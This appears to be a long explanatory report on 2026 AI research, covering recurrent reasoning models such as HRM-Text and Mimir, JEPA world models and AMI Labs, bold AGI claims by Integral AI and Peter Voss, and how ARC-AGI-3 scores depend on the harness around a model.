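Outsiders cannot check much of this. Evaluators from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the 29.5% without access to the model's parameters. The paper calls their work independent, but they co-authored the paper. They used public tasks, and HRM's score had fallen nine points when ARC Prize tested it on hidden ones. Pathway keeps the exact update rules, the model's dimensions and the full training recipe secret, so nobody else can run the kind of ablation that explained HRM's score.

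### Where BDH-CQ's rules break down

Engdahl and colleagues tested the model's limits on puzzles they generated after training. In one series, the model had to sort colored bars from shortest to tallest after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly always right with up to five bars. It solved 29 of 36 puzzles with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. Only three of its answers to the eight-bar puzzles were the right size.

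A person who learns the rule "shortest to tallest" from four bars can also sort eight. BDH-CQ seems to have learned a procedure that works only on puzzles close in size to those it has seen, much as GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers far more reliably than five-digit ones.

Adding one longer example recovered much of the lost accuracy. In a separate run with 24 eight-bar grids, the model got none right when all of its examples were short and 13 right when one of them had eight bars. A similar change fixed its errors with frames nested five deep, raising the score from 19 of 24 to 24. Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the model failed on nested frames mostly because it didn't extend the rule. They think that sorting many bars also strains its ability to carry out the rule, since it still failed on 11 grids after seeing a full-length example.

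The model extended other rules without error. It stretched lines farther and copied patterns to more places than in the examples, and it applied new color codes with up to eight colors.

The model had much more trouble when one part of a puzzle determined what to do with another. In one test, the number of marked cells showed how far to move a shape. The model solved 12 of 40 puzzles when an example had used the same number, and none of 120 when no example had. It failed even when the missing number lay between two that it had seen. In another test, a marker in the corner showed which of two rules to use, and the model solved 57% of the puzzles. It solved every puzzle when the marker varied but the rule stayed the same.

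Most useful work involves conditions of this kind. A payroll clerk who has seen the overtime calculation for two hours and for four should be able to do it for three. Engdahl and colleagues hope larger models and longer training will help, and they plan to try language, mathematics and ARC-AGI-2. They also say that in early experiments, models of 1 to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like a transformer's, but they have not published the measurements.

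### HRM-Text and the move to language

Sapient has already taken HRM from puzzles to language, but the change is difficult. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) reports that an HRM with 109 million parameters reached a loss of 4.93 on web text, compared with 3.20 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 138 equally likely tokens for HRM and 25 for GPT-2. HRM also took twice as long to train. The paper promotes a rival design, so its experiments may not have used the best settings for HRM.

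In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the design more stable and scaled it to a billion parameters. The fast and slow modules each have 16 layers, and the model runs two cycles of three fast updates followed by one slow update. It rescales its working states after every module run so that they cannot keep growing. Training first traces errors back through two module runs, then gradually increases this to five.

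HRM-Text also skips ordinary pretraining and learns only from instructions paired with responses. Its loss counts only the tokens in the response, so it isn't trained to predict the instruction. Each token in the instruction can draw on the whole instruction, whereas each token in a GPT model can draw only on earlier ones.

Training HRM-Text took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,472. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5 2B, which has twice as many parameters, scored 64.5% on MMLU and 53.0% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues estimate that HRM-Text used 96 to 432 times less training compute than the open models they compared it with.

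In their own ablation, however, most of the improvement came from the new way of training. They started with a standard transformer trained on the same question-answer pairs and added the changes one by one, keeping training compute equal.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Reading questions (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| + loss on the response only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
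| + reading the question both ways | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 | 75.3 |
| + HRM architecture | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 82.2 |

The two training changes contributed more than the architecture on seven of the paper's eight tests. The architecture added 7 to 10 points on the four tests shown here, a more convincing gain than in the ARC Prize audit. Part of that gain comes from depth and repetition. The best 3-billion-parameter transformer trained with about the same computation scored 56.7 on MMLU, four points below HRM-Text.

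A design that does better on 1,000 Sudokus may still be the wrong choice for language. TRM's single shared network beat HRM's two modules on Sudoku, but at a billion parameters it was unstable in training and scored only 67.6% on GSM8K. A smaller version did about as well as an HRM of the same size but needed twice as much computation.

It is still unclear how much the two speeds help with language. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers added a second working state and a fast-slow schedule to a recurrent language model. The model's scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks, fell by more than a point on three others, and fell much more on a competition mathematics test. But the model used one shared network for both speeds, so the test does not rule out a benefit from HRM-Text's separate modules.

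### Independent checks of HRM-Text

In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested HRM-Text as part of a Danish project and got scores close to Sapient's: 58.7% on MMLU, 84.8% on GSM8K and 56.0% on MATH. They also tested it on tasks Sapient had not reported. The model did poorly in Danish and scored 0.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

According to Sapient Intelligence's release page for the model, *HRM-Text-1B*, this was to be expected because the training data contained no code datasets and was mostly English. The company describes the model as a starting point for further training and warns that its answers to open-ended requests are uneven. It adds that other developers raised its programming scores to around 40 to 50 by training it on about a billion tokens of code.

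Schneider-Kamp and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tasks dominate HRM-Text's training data. Several of the benchmarks in the original comparison are also multiple-choice, so some of its advantage over models trained on general text probably comes from practice with that format. Some of the training answers also came from larger reasoning models, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of training those models.

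The Danish team then trained Mimir, a model with the same architecture and 1.78 billion parameters, on 161 datasets, including code and Danish text. The latest version scored 73.2% on HumanEval. It averaged 77.8% on seven English tests, slightly above Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about five times its size. On mathematics and code, it averaged 71.1%, compared with 85.8% for Qwen.

Mimir also provided a test of whether running a recurrent model for longer helps on hard problems. HRM had improved on Sudoku when Wang and colleagues allowed it more passes than in training, but Mimir did not benefit from extra repetition. Adding fast updates left most scores about the same or slightly lower. Adding a third slow cycle reduced its GSM8K score from 86.7% to 0.5%, because it stopped producing readable answers.

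HRM-Text and Mimir have nearly the same architecture, but Mimir can program fairly well and HRM-Text can't program at all. The most likely reason is the training data, although Mimir is also larger and was trained for longer. A much larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote and checked some of Mimir's training data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues expect Mimir to be weak in fields that its data barely covers, and weaker there than models pretrained on the wider web.

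## World models as an alternative to language models

HRM-Text and Mimir changed how a model computes, but they still learned from text. Yann LeCun, who argued with Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists, thinks text is the wrong starting point. He wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the AI's own actions. If a robot predicts that a push will knock a glass off the table, it can choose another movement.

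The idea of a world model comes from psychology. According to 虎嗅网, Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

A model could learn about the world by predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts the next word. But much of a video is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where nobody can predict the exact position of every blade of grass.

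In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next, called an embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers, and the model learns what to include in it. For example, when predicting video, it can leave out the details of the grass and keep the path of a ball.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of video clips. An encoder E summarizes the visible parts, x, and a predictor P uses that summary to guess the summaries of the hidden parts, whose positions are Δ. A second encoder, Ē, sees the whole clip y and supplies the correct answers. Training reduces the total difference between the two on the hidden parts:

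loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁.

This loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoders give every clip the same summary, such as a list of zeros, the predictor can always be right by outputting zeros, without having learned anything.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making Ē a slow-moving copy of E. After each training step, the copy's parameters θ̄ move slightly toward the main encoder's parameters θ:

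θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, with m just below 1.

Training never adjusts Ē directly to reduce the loss, so the model can't directly change its targets to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) notes that the theory behind it is still poorly understood.

Their own model instead uses a single encoder and an explicit penalty, which grows as the summaries' values along 1,024 random directions depart from a bell curve. If the summaries collapsed and became identical, those values would form a spike and raise the loss. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours.

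A model can avoid collapse and still lose information that matters. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that models with three common safeguards, including the slow-moving copy and the bell-curve penalty, still mixed up tipped and upright cups. This is a serious problem for robots because planners usually choose actions by how close the predicted summary is to the goal's summary.

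JEPA also departs less from current AI than its name suggests. The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, and they differ from a language model mainly in their training data and in what they predict.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder has about a billion parameters. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with no information about anyone's actions. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts. This predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned how each movement of the arm changes the encoder's summary of the scene.

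The robot receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements, picks the movements whose results come closest to the goal, and samples new ones near them. After repeating this ten times, it makes the best movement, looks again and replans.

The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with objects new to it. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating demonstrations and had trained on far more robot data.

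| Success rate (20 trials per task) | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but people helped the robot. For picking up and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one showing the object already in the gripper. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot was also slow, taking 16 seconds to plan each action, or almost five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task. Cosmos, a rival world model that generates video, needed four minutes for each action and never completed the task.

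### Newer JEPA models

Meta has since scaled up the approach. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. As training compute increased, prediction error fell smoothly, as it does in language models, and success at simulated tasks rose.

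In their simulations, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² operations, could solve the tasks that involved handling objects and planning several steps ahead. On the real robot, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

Other researchers have improved the planning. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) kept V-JEPA 2's encoder but replaced the usual measure of distance to the goal. With this change, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 using the distance measure. It completed 94 when given a typed instruction instead of a picture. Each planning step took 1.2 seconds. However, this model had also trained on 200 recordings from the same arm, so its test was easier than V-JEPA 2-AC's.

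Planning far ahead is harder because errors build up with every predicted step. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several world models, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In a simulated maze, the top level represents a four-legged robot's position but not the details of its legs. It plans a rough route, and the lower levels work out the movements. Three levels raised success from 18% to 73%, while a fourth lowered it to 63%. On real-robot data, the researchers only checked the plans against recordings.

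All of these results concern robots, real or simulated. V-JEPA 2 also answered questions about videos, scoring 84.0 on one test, but only after Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the seed round at $1.03 billion and the company's value at $3.5 billion before the investment. AMI Labs says it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It expects to use them in factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare.

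The forecasting service FutureSearch reports that, as of mid-November 2026, the company had announced no product, model or benchmark result, and its leaders did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years. People who work there have produced research, including H-JEPA. French Tech Journal, which tracks the company, also lists a robot planner that succeeded at 70% of pick-and-place tasks without additional training data. FutureSearch notes that this result came from the laboratory's own test, which did not compare the planner with leading language models.

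FutureSearch gives AMI Labs a 15% chance of beating such models before 2028 on a widely recognized or independently verified test. That seems reasonable for a company that has barely begun, and failing by then would be only weak evidence that JEPA doesn't work. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has called world models and language models complementary and avoids the term AGI.

### LeCun's case against language models

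LeCun bases his main argument on how little experience children need. Within months, a child learns about gravity and learns that hidden objects still exist. Language models are trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, yet, as he told The Decoder, there are still "no robots that can clear the dinner table". He thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching, and that a system can't plan properly unless it can predict what its actions will do.

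Yann LeCun also thinks language models' fluency misleads people. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

A 2024 study described by 虎嗅网 offers some experimental support for this. Researchers trained a language model on directions for taxi trips in New York. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map. However, the model was trained for one purpose, so the result may not apply to much larger models.

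The strongest evidence against LeCun comes from robotics, where his argument should be safest. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple connected general AI models to robot arms through a harness called AMP1. The model receives camera images, writes code, commands the arm directly and checks the results as it works. It works without demonstrations or ready-made skills such as grasping.

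With Claude Opus 5.5, the arm succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across twelve tasks, such as nesting cups by size or pushing cubes into a row with a spatula. Two leading systems trained specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison somewhat favoured AMP1 because it could recover from errors in the arm's controller that ended the other systems' trials. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the other systems also often picked up the wrong object.

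Some of the arm's solutions look like the physical understanding that LeCun expected language models to lack. When the gripper couldn't pick up a book lying flat, the model first pushed it to the edge of the table. In simulation, the same harness succeeded 35.2% of the time with Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. Better general models thus made better robot controllers, although Anthropic may also have trained the newer one on similar tasks.

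The model could also learn from practice by keeping notes, a crude form of the persistent memory that AMI Labs wants to build. On simulated two-armed tasks, practising each task this way raised its success rate on new layouts from 26.4% to 84.1%, with no change to its parameters.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the result, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). It is hard to say that a system that contributed to this proof merely appears smart. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, replies that Alpöge guided the work over several months and that Claude could not have done it alone. This is a fair objection to calling Claude an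 AGI, but a weaker one to the view that language models can reason.

LeCun and Marcus have also said, according to French Tech Journal, that their criticisms were about a "pure LLM". Today's leading models go well beyond text prediction by taking in images, practising through reinforcement learning and running code. Images were essential to the Apple result, where replacing them with written descriptions cut the simulated success rate from 82.8% to 36.8%. If the criticism applies only to models trained solely on text, it is much less important and gives little reason to think that the companies now extending those models have reached a dead end.

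The efficiency argument is stronger. Opus 5.5 needed far more training than a toddler does to nest cups. It was also slow, with successful trials taking 280 seconds on average, 211 of which the robot spent waiting for the model's output. Small world models may be a much more efficient way to control a robot, even if they aren't necessary for general ability. The Apple study did not test a JEPA, so nobody yet knows how one would compare with Opus 5.5 on the same tasks.

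World models may not be enough either. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told 虎嗅网's source that the term "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She said researchers don't know what such a model should include, or whether representing the physical world would produce general intelligence.

### Integral AI and Peter Voss

Two much smaller companies have made bolder claims than AMI Labs. On 8 December 2025, Integral AI, a Tokyo company led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". The entrepreneur Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term AGI in 2002, is building a system meant to learn any cognitive job that an educated remote worker could. Voss says in *The Secret is Out* that it would run on a single off-the-shelf computer.

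| | Integral AI | Voss |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | A model that learns new skills by itself, safely, and with no more energy than a person | Language and reasoning at the level of a three- or four-year-old, with a plan to reach adult level |
| Demonstrated | An interactive sandbox, and robots that the company says learned new skills without supervision | No public demonstration of the current system |
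| Published | An announcement without a paper or test scores | An outline of the design in 2002 and a description of the plan, without test scores |
| Outside tests | None named | None named |

Integral AI defines AGI as a system that can learn unfamiliar skills without existing data or human help, without dangerous side effects, and with no more energy than a person would use to learn the same skill. The energy condition is easy to measure. A person uses roughly 100 watts, so 50 hours of practice takes about 5 kilowatt-hours. A 700-watt AI chip would use that much in about seven hours. But the company did not report how much energy its model used or which skills the model learned.

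The launch consisted of a press release, a web page and a post on X, according to the article *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, found the claim credible after interviewing Tarifi, though an interview can only establish what Tarifi believes he has built. Tarifi told him that the model plans, acts, generates its own training data and keeps updating its parameters without forgetting old skills. If true, that would solve one of the main problems with current language models.

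Voss's twelve-person team took a commercial call-centre system, removed the rules that people had written for that job and added vision. About half the team now writes lessons and tests for the system, which is meant to progress through the stages of child development until it can learn from books mostly by itself. Voss says the work has so far taken less than ten person-years and required no spending on cloud computing. He thinks 50 more people could finish it in 18 to 24 months.

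This closely resembles Lenat's plan for Cyc, in which people would teach the system by hand until it could read. Lenat also believed that the main obstacle was the labour required, and Cyc never reached that point. Voss's system learns from examples and exercises instead of statements in logic, so it won't necessarily fail for the same reason. But early progress with a teacher is weak evidence that the system will soon be able to learn without one. Both companies also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and Voss ends his account by asking for a strategic partner.

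### What would settle such a claim

Voss's claim would be unusually easy to test. He could give the computer to an outside group, which would disconnect it from the internet so that no larger model could help. The group would pick tasks that his team had never seen, teach them to the system and to people with no experience of them, and compare how much instruction each needed. With Integral AI's robots, testers would also have to measure electricity use, rule out remote control and retest earlier skills to see whether the model had forgotten them.

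The test would need a lot of tasks. If a system passes all n tasks drawn at random from a collection, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A system that passes 20 out of 20 tasks could still fail up to 14% of the time, while passing 300 out of 300 lowers that limit to 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to the collection of tasks tested. Passing 300 warehouse tasks would show that a robot is reliable in warehouses, but not that it could learn bookkeeping.

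A high score would also not show that the new design was responsible for it. As with Sapient's HRM, finding out would require running the model with parts replaced. Integral AI's announcement gives outsiders no way to do this, and Voss plans to release his technology only after his own team has validated it.

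## ARC-AGI-3 and the 2026 ARC Prize

ARC-AGI-3 already works much like the test that would settle Voss's claim. Players get unfamiliar games without instructions, developers can't see most of the games beforehand, and untrained people play them for comparison. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but only with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

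### How the scoring works

An agent's result on each level depends on how its number of actions, a, compares with h, the baseline from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 people. *Memento 3* (2026), a paper on a self-improving agent, gives the formula for a completed level:

e = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An unfinished level earns zero. The levels in a game then count in proportion to their number, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, so the third level has three times the weight of the first. Suppose a game has three levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent finishes the first in 20 actions and the second in 40, then gets stuck on the third. It earns 1, 0.25 and 0, and its score is

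(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%.

A low score can therefore have different causes. An agent that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 7.8%, but an agent that played efficiently and got stuck early in most games might score the same. An agent reaches the cap of 1.15 by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions doesn't raise its score further.

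### What went wrong in the spring

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models' games to find the reasons for these scores.

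Most often, a model identified what a button did but not how to use it to solve the game. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus had identified that one button turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two actions.

The models also mistook the games for ones from their pretraining. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were *Breakout*, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Broad pretraining was a handicap here because it included many similar-looking games.

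Even completing a level could mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required the correct rule, and Opus never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right one but then kept considering others.

### OpenAI's objection to the harness

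In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best verified score to 7.8%. That was a large improvement but still very low for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The result puzzled OpenAI, which gave its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a record of its actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, which kept the reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the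 output tokens. It also finished all six levels of the bucket game, in which no leading model had got past the first level.

Outside developers had gone much further by then. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes down the game's rules as a program, tests that program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. The same model got very different scores on the 25 public games depending on the software around it:

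| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

None of these harnesses changed the model's parameters. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the last figure somewhat. They reported that figure themselves, and ARC Prize did not verify it.

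Developers can also study the public games while they design a harness. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes ARC Prize's own Human Intelligence Harness, into which the foundation built as much human intelligence as possible. It scored 95.3% in April, when the models' own verified scores were below 1%. A high score on the public games may therefore reflect what the designers understood about them.

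Memory and code alone weren't enough. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a harness that provides both, scored only 5.2% in May. Almost all the entries that scored near 100% required the model to check its theory of a game against the recorded moves before relying on it, which addresses the mistakes ARC Prize had seen in the spring.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, the two features OpenAI had asked for.

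| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

The reasoning setting greatly affected Astra's performance with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter was cheaper at every reasoning setting. In games Astra solved with both harnesses, it finished 3.66 times faster with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

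Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, and reported that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after launch. But the title understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same two features, even though it was tested on the public games, where models had tended to do better. Scores on ARC Prize's own harness also rose sharply, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

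The adapter lets the model remember why it made its last move, but adds no knowledge of the games. Any human player would remember their reasons too, so in this respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer.

ARC Prize responded to the dispute by publishing both kinds of score from then on. It kept the standard harness because that harness tests every company's model under the same conditions and provides all the information needed to solve the games. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it.

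The choice of harness also affects which model scores highest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in results released on December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

### How Astra compared with people

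With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even an AI able to solve the games to need far more exploration than a person. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people.

A count of actions leaves out what the agent learned beforehand. ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, so some of Astra's efficiency could come from practice on such games.

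Astra was also much more expensive than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, so Astra cost roughly 19 to 27 times as much. That gap may not last. A harness called baseline1 scored 99.0% on the public games for $400, or $16 per game, its developer reported in July.

Astra's notes suggest how it avoided the mistakes of the spring. It recorded each game in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it should lengthen the color 8 mechanism and then shorten the color 10 one. In another, it noted the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Earlier models also wrote notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's much more precise. Astra's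 notes reduced a picture to a few objects and rules that it could plan with.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize counts these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

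### The offline competition

Astra could not enter the ARC Prize competition because entries must run offline on limited hardware and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on that version's static puzzles. The public standings during the year use semi-private tasks, while the final ranking uses fully private ones. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, each entry can use one graphics chip and run for up to nine hours.

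NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. The runner-up scored 16.5%. ARC Prize presented these results under the heading "New ideas still needed." Chollet and colleagues found that the year's main advance was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. They thought leading models could still reason well only about things their training had covered.

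A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that this score came from the hidden tasks. Four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

A typical person averages about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so Chen's system did much better than a typical person on puzzles of this kind. Leaked tasks are also less likely to explain its score than a commercial model's, because nobody had to send the private tasks to an AI company.

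### Large models on small machines

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes Chen's design, so the 91.25% result is not yet evidence for or against new architectures. The other leading entries adapted pretrained language models, where their designs are known.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the public standings. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently write programs that turn the example inputs into outputs. Another agent then inspects their work and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful code. Its parameters stay fixed during the test games, except in one entry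 that switched after six hours to a second set prepared in advance.

Much of the work went into fitting the model into the available memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, but the competition's chips have 96 gigabytes of memory. Frieder removed some of the model's specialized parts, known as experts, and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would need about 66 gigabytes. Further training then helped the compressed model imitate the original.

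Tufa Labs took first place among the ARC-AGI-3 entries in June with The Duck, in which a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters plays by writing and running short Python programs (ARC Prize, 2026). Second and third place went to systems built on a model of similar size, Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools hindered the model, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The third-placed entry included extra software for proposing and judging several moves, but its best run had that software switched off.

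These results support the idea that a system of modest size can learn unfamiliar games. The model has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it can run on one chip. But the hardware limit applies only during the test. Alibaba and Google had already pretrained these models, so the winning scores do not show how well a new system trained on the same hardware could do.

Small systems without pretraining also improved, but they scored much lower. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% in the ARC-AGI-2 public standings, compared with Frieder's 87.22%. A year earlier, HRM scored only 2% on the semi-private tasks.

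These systems have struggled especially with the move to harder puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, using the puzzles' own examples as HRM did. It matched HRM and TRM on ARC-AGI-1 but solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot, which has no neural network, may be the most unusual new design. It searches for the short programs that best reproduce a puzzle's examples, using built-in ideas about objects and shapes (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each, thousands of times cheaper than the 2025 winner. A combination of the two scored 31.53% in the public standings. So unconventional designs can still contribute, particularly where cost matters.

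ARC Prize got the new ideas it had called for, but the ones that worked best were mostly ways of using a pretrained model. Frieder concluded that no single component was responsible for the results. The approach still needed a model that could write programs, which the HRM and TRM networks can't do.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's results. It called the results a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. But Astra had matched people's efficiency, measured in actions, on only one narrow family of games, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn.

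The games' fixed rules and definite goals also make them much tidier than most work. When a manager tries to improve a hospital, for example, staff may respond differently to the same change, and people may disagree about whether shorter waits or longer consultations count as an improvement.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks leading models can now work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. It considers the ability to invent still missing. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

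## The forecast of human-level AI trained on one graphics card

The leading ARC Prize entries with known designs depended on models that companies had pretrained on far more hardware than one graphics card. A minority of researchers think a better design could work without such pretraining. The boldest version of their view is that someone could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single graphics card made for video games.

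### Deep insights or accumulated content

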